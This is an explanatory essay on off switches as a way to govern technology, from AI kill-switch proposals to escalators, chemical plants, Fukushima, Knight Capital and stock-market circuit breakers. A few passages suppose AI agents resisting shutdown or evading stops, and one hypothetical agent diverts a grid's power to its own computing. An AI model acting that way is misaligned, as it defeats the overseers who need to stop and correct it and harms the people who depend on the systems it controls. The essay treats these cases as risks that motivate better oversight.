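# Off switches and kill switches as a way to govern technology

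## What an off switch does and what it assumes

An off switch, or kill switch, is any means of ending a system's operation quickly. It can be a red button on a machine, an automatic valve in a refinery, an order grounding a type of aircraft, or a command that cuts off access to a computer service. Refineries and chemical plants have shutdown systems built to common standards, and in 2026 American policymakers proposed requiring something similar for artificial intelligence. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that some of these proposals would also let government officials order a shutdown.

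A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as code, browsers and accounts, often over many steps and with little human supervision. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

An off switch limits harm that is under way or about to begin. It comes between prevention, which makes a failure less likely through testing, guard rails, speed limits or narrow permissions, and repair, which deals with the damage afterwards. It does not undo what has already happened. In an example from the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), switching off an AI agent that has sold off an investor's portfolio leaves the sales standing, and reversing them is slow, costly and incomplete. Perez's *The Law of Stop* describes a stop as a fail-safe,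 the mechanism people turn to when the ordinary safeguards have failed. A stop is therefore much narrower than continuous oversight, which involves inspection, monitoring and reporting throughout a system's life. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda drawn up around an international conference on AI safety, likewise lists the off switch as one tool among many. It combines risk assessment, safe development and control after release, so that each layer can catch what the others miss.

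### The switch and the act of stopping

Perez's main point is that people and institutions have to do the stopping, and a switch is only a device they can use. His simplest case is an escalator accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of the escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them until a transit employee arrived at 5:21. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to credit the campaign for the faster response, but the first shows that people may not press a working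 stop button even when it is in plain view.

Using an off switch needlessly can also cause harm. An emergency stop halts an escalator at once and can injure the people standing on it. For years Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider there too.

Perez divides stopping into four questions: what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. These are easy to answer for an escalator, because the button stops the whole machine, anyone may press it, and anyone can see a trapped rider. With an AI agent, the developer, the company that deploys it and the operator of the computers can each stop only part of the activity. The firm that would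 have to act on the evidence also holds much of it.

Legislation can easily require an off switch without setting rules for its use. The European Union's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to halt a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or similar procedure and bring it to a safe state. As Perez points out, the Act does not specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. He also calls stopping a legal and social problem more than an engineering one. This is perhaps too strong, because a stop needs both rules and engineering, and he accepts that no rule can shorten the time a train physically needs to brake.

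### Five questions

The case for relying on an off switch usually goes unargued, because it seems obvious that a machine can be turned off. Often that is right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI could lead to catastrophe, grant that disconnecting a model on known hardware is practical and effective. They then set out what the argument takes for granted: that someone identifies the danger in time, that the danger sits in components within reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. Their analysis is conceptual and brings no new data, but anyone can check these assumptions against real technologies. Adding the human side of the decision, and what happens afterwards, gives five questions:

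1. Can anyone notice the danger in time?
2. Can a stop reach everything that must stop?
3. Is off a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system causes no further harm?
4. Does someone have the authority and the will to stop it?
5. Does the stop end the harm, or can the system, its users or its copies carry on?

Noticing a problem depends on a trigger, the evidence or measured threshold that justifies a stop. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people detect a problem, understand it, decide and then intervene, with each step taking time. An automatic limit can shorten this sequence by acting on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. Some dangers, though, give no single clear sign. Perez describes an office assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step would justify turning it off. Such drift can still be detected if someone has installed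 a monitor. In one study Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened.

An off switch needs enough reach to stop a whole process, not only one component. Several copies of an AI system may be running at once, in different companies or countries, and other software may already be acting on their outputs. A switch with a wider reach also does more damage. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast cutting power to a single chip with cutting it to an entire data centre, and advise looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. Whoever orders the shutdown must also know where the trouble comes from, who controls the relevant switch, how to contact them, and how to check that the shutdown has worked.

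How safe it is to switch a system off depends on the system. People can still use a stopped escalator as a staircase, but a chemical plant that loses power in mid-reaction may explode. A car's driving software cannot just stop working on a motorway, so Song and colleagues list handing critical tasks to another system among the main difficulties of shutdown. A system's fallback is whatever does its work while it is off. Perez imagines an AI agent that manages a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Turning off the agent does not restart the plants. Restarting them takes days, and if the country has no other water, the population goes without in the meantime.

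Stopping a system takes both authority and will, and a person may have one without the other. Stopping authority is the legal or institutional power to order or carry out a stop. The person nearest the danger may lack it, like the child in another of Perez's scenarios who is alone with an overheating, internet-connected oven and has no account to control it. People who do have the power may not use it. Airline pilots are supposed to break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of cases. AI's record so far is similar. Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents he analysed. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation that depends on a system can keep both the legal right and the physical means to switch it off, and still find this very hard to do because it has no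 workable alternative.

Harm may also continue after a system is switched off. With AI, the clearest reason is that model weights are easy to copy. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete its own copy and still be unable to prove that no others exist.

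An AI agent may also act to prevent its own shutdown, which no escalator or chemical reaction can do. Companies are building emergency shutoffs for that case, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. The way agents are built offers a partial answer, because a model only produces output and ordinary software turns that output into actions. Perez notes that revoking the software's passwords or cutting its connection works regardless of the model's output, as long as the agent cannot alter those controls.

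### When a stop is worth its cost

Every stop has a cost, including the harm to people who rely on the system, and alarms are sometimes false. A simple rule shows how these considerations fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, *h* the harm that a stop would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of stopping. The operator pays *c* whether or not the alarm turns out to be true. Leaving the system on means accepting an average loss of *p* × *h*. So the operator should stop when

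*p* × *h* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *h*.

Suppose that *h* is 100. If stopping the system causes a loss of 1, any chance above 1% that the alarm is true justifies a stop. If the loss is 50, the chance has to exceed 50%. The danger is the same in both cases, but as people depend more on the system, they lose more when it is switched off, so a stop requires stronger evidence. Once the loss exceeds 100, even an alarm that is certain to be true does not justify a stop.

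These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody measures harm and disruption on one agreed scale, and for a kind of disaster that has never happened, *p* is little better than a guess. The rule is still useful for seeing which direction each factor shifts the decision.

Waiting usually improves the evidence about *p*, the chance of harm, but it also reduces *h*, the harm that stopping can still avert. If half the damage is done before anyone acts, *h* falls from 100 to 50, and if stopping costs 50, the operator could not justify it even when certain of the harm. A good fallback makes stopping easier to justify. If it cuts the cost of stopping from 50 to 10 while *h* is still 100, a chance of harm above 10% is enough.

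Milder measures also change the calculation. Graduated intervention means a range of steps short of full shutdown, such as slowing a system, restricting it, suspending it or returning to an earlier version. Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 5 units and prevents 40 of the 100 units of harm. At a 30% chance that the alarm is true, the restriction prevents 12 units of harm on average for a loss of 5, while a full shutdown prevents 30 for a loss of 50. The restriction is the better choice here and remains so until the chance reaches 75%. At 30%, an operator who could only shut the system down completely would do better to leave it running.

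The decision to stop also depends on who bears the losses. If a company bears the whole cost of a shutdown, 50, but only 50 of the 100 in harm, it never gains by stopping, however strong the evidence. For society as a whole, the threshold for stopping is still a 50% chance of harm. Perez likewise warns that the party profiting from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. This is a reason to give someone outside the company the power to order a stop. But an official who would be blamed for a disaster and bears none of the cost of an outage may stop too readily. Perez therefore wants the law to weigh the risk of stopping too much as well as the risk of stopping too little.

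### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology tends to become harder to stop as it ages. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

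Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time these effects were plain, decades later, the car was very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this to growing interdependence. Other technologies come to rely on the established one, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. In the stopping rule, *c* is small while *p* and *h* are unknown, and it has grown by the time they are known.

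Collingridge expected early prediction to fail, so in response to the dilemma he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He called this property corrigibility. Genus and Stirling list related advice from his work, such as keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones with specialised infrastructure. An off switch with a tested fallback fits this advice well.

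Croy makes the good objection that Collingridge's advice gives a developer no way to decide how much corrigibility to buy. Corrigibility costs money, and if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out the value of monitoring it either. Croy would settle for making sure that some of the options under development are easy to correct. For off switches, the objection applies most strongly to the fallback, because keeping a second system ready, or staff who can still do the work by hand, costs money for years with no visible return.

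Societies have also controlled risky technologies better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes of the past forty years, although Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the worst case. The article credits several layers of backup, a fairly small number of facilities or highly standardised designs, and technically competent operators. It finds control harder where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit that description, but its hardware does not, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

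Barnett applies similar reasoning to AI by rating how reversible various developments would be. He considers society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible. Because the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it, he recommends that governments secure the ability to restrain AI now, while doing so is still fairly easy.

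## Emergency stops in factories, chemical plants and nuclear reactors

An off switch works about as well for an escalator as for any machine, because stopping an escalator is nearly always safe, but someone has to press the button. In the fatal accident at Davis station in February 2026, about a dozen people walked past the trapped man, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, and nobody called 911 for roughly 18 minutes. Perez mentions two who pulled at the man briefly and then moved on, so they presumably saw that he was in trouble but did not think of the button.

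In the July accident on the same escalator, another rider pressed the button within about two minutes, and the trapped woman was left with a hand injury. The transit authority's campaign may not be the only reason for the quicker response. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rescuer was the person ahead of her on the escalator, whereas in February people were passing on the adjacent staircase. Someone riding the escalator has more reason to think about stopping it. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach, so that they don't have to search in an emergency.

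Letting anyone stop a machine also makes it hard to hold someone responsible for a needless stop. In a 1997 Maryland case that Perez cites, the court would not presume that a department store was to blame for an escalator accident, because any customer could have pressed the stop button.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Escalators can stop in more than one way. For ordinary halts Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop", which brings the steps to rest gently within 60 inches, about a metre and a half. The emergency button stops them at once. Factory engineers make a similar distinction in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a manual for industrial robots, lists its three types of stop:

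- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

A heavy grinding wheel may spin for a long time after its power is cut. A category 1 stop can be quicker because it can use the motor as a brake, but it relies on the controls, which may be what has failed. Category 2 is convenient when work will soon resume, but it leaves the motor powered, so a fault could start it again. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's glossary, therefore rules out category 2 for stopping a machine in a dangerous situation.

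The choice between the other two depends on the machine. Control Design's trade article *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes emergency stops as generally category 1. *Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's international standard for emergency stop functions, bases the choice on a risk assessment, which seems the better rule.

ISO also requires that one human action be enough to trigger the stop, and the person who takes it should not have to weigh the consequences first. The designer must therefore make sure in advance that stopping creates no new hazard, which sometimes means leaving part of the machine on. For example, a magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a tool cuts it, and the piece could fly off if the magnet lost power along with the motor.

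An emergency stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself restart the machine, which takes a separate decision. A button normally stops the whole machine, but the standard allows it to cover only part of the linked machinery where stopping all of it would add to the danger. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also forbids using the button as a substitute for guards and other protection, so even in factories, where the off switch works well, it is only a backup.

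### Bringing a chemical plant down in order

A chemical plant can remain dangerous after its power is cut. In some vessels, two liquids react and give off heat, which a stirrer and a flow of cooling water help carry away. If someone cuts all the power, the stirrer and cooling pumps stop, but the liquids keep reacting and the temperature rises. Many reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C of warming. At that rate, 30°C of warming would make the liquids produce heat about eight times as fast. Heat loss through the vessel's walls increases much more slowly, so heat builds up and the vessel may burst or release toxic gas.

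To shut this vessel down safely, the operators therefore close the feed first, keep stirring and cooling until the reaction dies down, release any remaining pressure, and only then turn off the pumps. American workplace law allows for such a procedure. Perez notes that when a court halts an operation because of imminent danger, its order cannot bar the people needed to close the plant down "in a safe and orderly manner".

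Operators cannot always do this in time, so plants also have automatic shutdown systems. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, covers every step from measurement to action. A sensor measures a condition such as the pressure in the vessel, and a logic unit compares the reading with a preset limit. If the reading crosses the limit, the logic unit moves valves to make the plant safe, for instance by closing the feed. Engineers keep this equipment separate from the plant's ordinary controls because a fault in those controls may have caused the problem.

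Most plants also stop if the shutdown system itself fails. Compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring, and an electric current keeps the air in place. When the logic unit cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. The same happens if a cable breaks or the power fails. Perez points out that this arrangement is common practice but that the standard does not require it.

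An automatic shutdown system will sometimes stop the plant needlessly, which costs money and carries some risk of its own. A common remedy is to fit three sensors and stop the plant when at least two detect danger. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger, the system misses it only when at least two sensors do, and the chance of that is about 3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or three in 10,000. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so the arrangement reduces both kinds of error, but only if the sensors fail independently.

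A shutdown valve may stand open for years before anyone needs it, and it can stick without anyone noticing. If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, it stays stuck for an average of half a year before they find out. The chance that it is stuck when an emergency comes is then about 1%. With a test every five years, the chance is about 5%. IEC 61511 grades shutdown functions by this kind of figure. The lowest grade allows a function to fail in 1% to 10% of the emergencies that call for it, and the third grade in 0.01% to 0.1%. A plant keeps its grade only by testing and maintenance, so the off switch depends on continuous oversight.

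A shutdown system can respond only to dangers it is able to measure. Perez cites a 2004 factory explosion in Glasgow, where corroded underground pipes leaked gas into a basement that had no gas detector. People can also misread alarms. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment, but staff blamed water collecting in the pipes, which had long caused harmless alarms. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

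Modern logic units run on software, which adds another weakness. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers in a petrochemical plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia. They discovered it because it accidentally tripped the controllers into their failed-safe state, which shut the plant down. Designing the controllers to stop the plant when they fail had also protected it against an attack, but only because the attacker made a mistake.

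### Who may order a plant to stop

Anyone may press an escalator's emergency stop button, but few people know how to shut down a refinery, so American federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". The worker who first notices the danger may not be one of them. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), that worker may refuse a task that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him, but his refusal does not shut down the plant.

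This gap mattered at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. Staff found a leak in a corroded pipe and spent more than two hours looking for its source while the unit kept running. The pipe then burst, and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 workers just before it caught fire. All survived, but about 15,000 people nearby later sought medical treatment.

California's refinery rule, in force since October 2017, gives every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. This division is sensible because it lets anyone raise the alarm and leaves the shutdown sequence to someone who knows it. But the operator may still keep the unit running, like pilots who do not abandon bad landings even though they have the authority to. Stopping a refinery unit means lost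 production and a difficult restart, and a leak may turn out to be small.

Governments can also shut plants down, but more slowly. According to Perez, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close an American plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do so. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days if going to court is impracticable. European law requires member states to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. These powers suit a plant that has become unsafe over months, such as one whose owner has neglected the pipes. When a vessel is overheating, the control room operators or the automatic system have to stop it.

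### The heat that remains in a reactor

A nuclear reactor has one of the fastest and most dependable off switches in industry. It produces heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons. The control system stops the chain reaction within seconds by driving neutron-absorbing rods into the core.

The core still produces heat after that. The fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and they give off energy as they decay. Control rods have no effect on this process. A standard approximation, which the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner developed, gives this decay heat as a share of the reactor's full power:

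share of full power = 0.0622 × [*t*^-0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^-0.2]

Here *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor ran before that. The first term falls very slowly, halving only when *t* grows 32-fold. The second term corrects for how long the reactor ran, since one that has run only briefly has built up fewer radioactive fragments.

Unit 1 at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. Assuming it had been running for a year, the formula gives these figures. The last column shows how much water the heat could boil away at ordinary pressure if the water was already at boiling point.

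| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 83 MW | 130 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 14 MW | 22 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 6 MW | 10 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 3 MW | 5 tonnes an hour |

In the first day after a stop, the decay heat adds up to less than nine minutes of running at full power, but that is enough to boil away more than 300 tonnes of water. A reactor is therefore safe only if something keeps cooling it for days afterwards. Cooling normally requires pumps that run on electricity, which the reactor no longer generates once it has shut down.

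At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a very large earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Emergency diesel generators took over, so at this point both the off switch and the fallback had worked. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded the generators, the switchgear that distributed their power, and some of the batteries.

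Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into a tank of cold water, condensed and flowed back. The operators had been turning this system on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it was off when the tsunami arrived. The loss of control power then sent several of its valves a signal to close. The designers had chosen this response so that the valves would seal off a burst pipe, but the reactor now needed them open for cooling.

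The fuel in Unit 1 began to melt that evening. Pumps that ran on the reactors' own steam kept Unit 3 cool for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for nearly three days, but then the fuel in both melted too. The hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, and explosions wrecked three of the reactor buildings. Roughly 150,000 people left their homes.

The automatic shutdown was still worthwhile. An hour later, Unit 1 was producing about a hundredth of the heat it produced at full power, which gave the operators hours to restore cooling instead of minutes at most. But the shutdown only reduced the heat to a level the cooling system could handle, and that system later failed.

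### Why several safeguards can fail together

Chemical plants and reactors both rely on layered control, a series of separate safeguards that should each catch what the others miss. In a chemical plant, an operator responds to an alarm, an automatic system shuts the process down if that fails, a relief valve releases the pressure if the shutdown fails too, and walls or basins contain whatever escapes. Layers make a complete failure less likely. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

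Complete failure is more likely if the safeguards share a weakness. If 5% of each one's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, the chance of that shared failure is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. The other 95% of failures are still independent, so each safeguard has a 0.095 chance of failing on its own, and the chance that all three do so is 0.095 × 0.095 × 0.095, or about 0.0009. The total chance of complete failure is therefore about 0.0059, or one time in 170. That is nearly six times as high as it would be if all failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for about 85% of the total.

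Adding more safeguards of the same kind then achieves little. A fourth would reduce the chance of all of them failing independently to one in 10,000, but the shared cause would still make the whole set fail about one time in 200. Keeping three safeguards and separating them better would help more. If only 1% of failures had a shared cause, all three would fail together about one time in 500.

At Fukushima Daiichi, for example, only one of the thirteen generators went on supplying power after the tsunami. Most of the others stood low down and depended on seawater for cooling. Two were air-cooled and still worked after the flood, but they couldn't supply power because water had reached their switchgear. The one that kept supplying power, at Unit 6, was also air-cooled, and its switchgear had stayed dry. It supplied both Unit 5 and Unit 6, and neither reactor melted down.

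Engineers can estimate from experience how often a generator will fail to start or a valve will stick, because these failures happen now and then. Shared failures, in which one cause affects several parts, are much harder to estimate because a plant can run for decades without one. For example, a maintenance team may make the same mistake on three valves, or one piece of malware may infect every controller. Routine tests give little warning of shared failures, because staff usually start emergency generators one at a time, with the building dry and the rest of the plant working.

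## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

Most professional trading now runs through computer programs, which can send orders faster than anyone can check them. Regulators therefore require off switches inside trading firms, at the exchanges, and across the whole market. Some require a person to decide to use them, while others activate automatically at a preset limit.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

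Knight Capital was an American broker whose orders made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with a disused piece of code.

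Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to various exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After this change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

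In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:00 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started running Power Peg. Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

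Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in an account for trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit could have stopped the router almost immediately.

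Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades before anyone understood the cause, but it would also have interrupted genuine customer orders, which may be why staff tried to repair it first.

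After the router stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and it took its loss on those. Its trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

### Limits and kill functions inside trading firms

American law already required controls against this kind of accident. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests an error. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply with the rule.

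Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

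The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, a small fraction of the trading loss. Knight had failed to install a good off switch even though trading firms have an unusually strong incentive to do so, since they bear much of the cost when their own software runs out of control.

European law also requires a firm to have a kill function, which must let it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues in an emergency. The requirement is in Article 12 of RTS 6, a set of technical standards under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one algorithm and leave the rest running.

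The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) clarifies that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders. The firm does not need one button connected to all its systems, and it may withdraw the orders gradually to avoid disrupting the market. Exchanges also need their own kill function. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks because it cannot do so itself, if erroneous duplicates appear, or after the exchange or a regulator suspends trading.

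At Knight, millions of orders had already become trades and the router kept sending more, so cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough. Limits that act before an order leaves the firm deal with this better. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises firms to add up the small orders an algorithm sends and check the total against the original order, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot exceed it. Firms must also have "hard blocks", limits that traders cannot override on their own. ESMA also recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader at a lower threshold. The briefing is not binding. It follows a 2024 review, prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, which found that most firms had such controls but that they were not always robust.

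The briefing also covers artificial intelligence, which neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses. ESMA is concerned that many small adjustments to an AI system could add up to a large change that nobody has tested, and it suggests that firms consider a new test whenever they retrain a machine-learning component. A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend or end its trading without that company's consent. The duty to have an off switch comes from financial law, because the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk and its stop-button requirement therefore does not apply.

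### Triggers set in advance

Exchanges also halt trading when prices move too far. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded at one cent. American exchanges now keep each share's price within a band around its recent average. For most large companies, the band is normally 5% either side of the average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

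Larger falls halt trading across the whole market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the American exchanges, their self-regulatory body and several large trading firms, describes three levels based on the S&P 500 index. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

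Because these triggers are fixed, nobody has to decide during a crash whether to halt trading. On 16 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index crossed the 7% line one second after the market opened. A committee could not have met in that time, and its members would probably have disagreed, since a halt helps some investors and hurts others. As losses mounted, Knight's staff had to weigh the harm of continuing against the harm of stopping. The exchanges had made that decision years before the 2020 crash, and investors knew the rule.

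Setting the triggers is still difficult, and the exchanges have changed them several times. They introduced the first ones in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in a day, and defined them in index points. The first trigger, 250 points, was then a fall of 12%. Share prices rose so much that by October 1997 a higher trigger of 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. A fall of that size halted trading that month. When trading resumed, prices fell further, and a second trigger closed the market for the day.

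The exchanges then switched to percentages, with halts at declines of 10%, 20% and 30%. The Flash Crash did not reach these levels, and it happened after 2:30 p.m., when the 10% halt no longer applied. The present levels date from 2012. A fixed trigger lets exchanges debate when to halt trading at a calmer time, but they have to revisit the decision as the market changes.

### China's four days with market-wide halts

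China introduced market-wide halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, but by 1:33 the index had fallen 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed at 9:58, about a minute after reopening. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

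The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, as saying that the halts were not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the two triggers were too low and too close together. Some told DW, the German broadcaster, that the halts had made investors afraid of being unable to sell.

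The prospect of a trading halt can cause some of the fall that the halt was supposed to contain. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor plans to sell some shares gradually over an afternoon. If the index nears a level that would close the market, the investor has a reason to sell them all before trading stops. Selling early pushes prices down toward the trigger, which gives other investors the same reason to hurry.

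Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second data on Chinese index futures, which are contracts that fix a price for the index now and settle later. As the index approached a trigger, neither the chance of a further price fall nor ordinary volatility rose, but sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. They found no such pattern in a comparison period before the halts existed, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered one. Investors also became more eager to trade near a trigger, while the supply of orders for them to trade against did not increase.

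Other studies of China also found a magnet effect. *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) found it in both individual shares and the market index as prices fell. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) examined a few shares that were rising towards their daily price ceilings while the market collapsed. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of a market-wide trigger. All this evidence comes from a system that lasted four trading days and halted the market on two of them, so it cannot show how much of the slump the halts caused.

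### The American halts of March 2020

The United States had four market-wide trading halts in March 2020, each triggered when the S&P 500 fell 7% below the previous day's close. The index fell further after each halt, to lows of 8.0%, 9.6%, 12.2% and 9.8% below the previous close, but never reached the second trigger at 13%. On another day it fell 6.1% but stopped short of the 7% trigger. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that neither trigger had pulled prices toward it, and that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

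This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because one near miss reveals little about the 7% trigger. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left investors little time to rush. The working group's members had also helped to run the system they were judging. Trading data still support the same conclusion. WFE, the international association of stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that returns stabilised afterwards on average. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed picture of the same events. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

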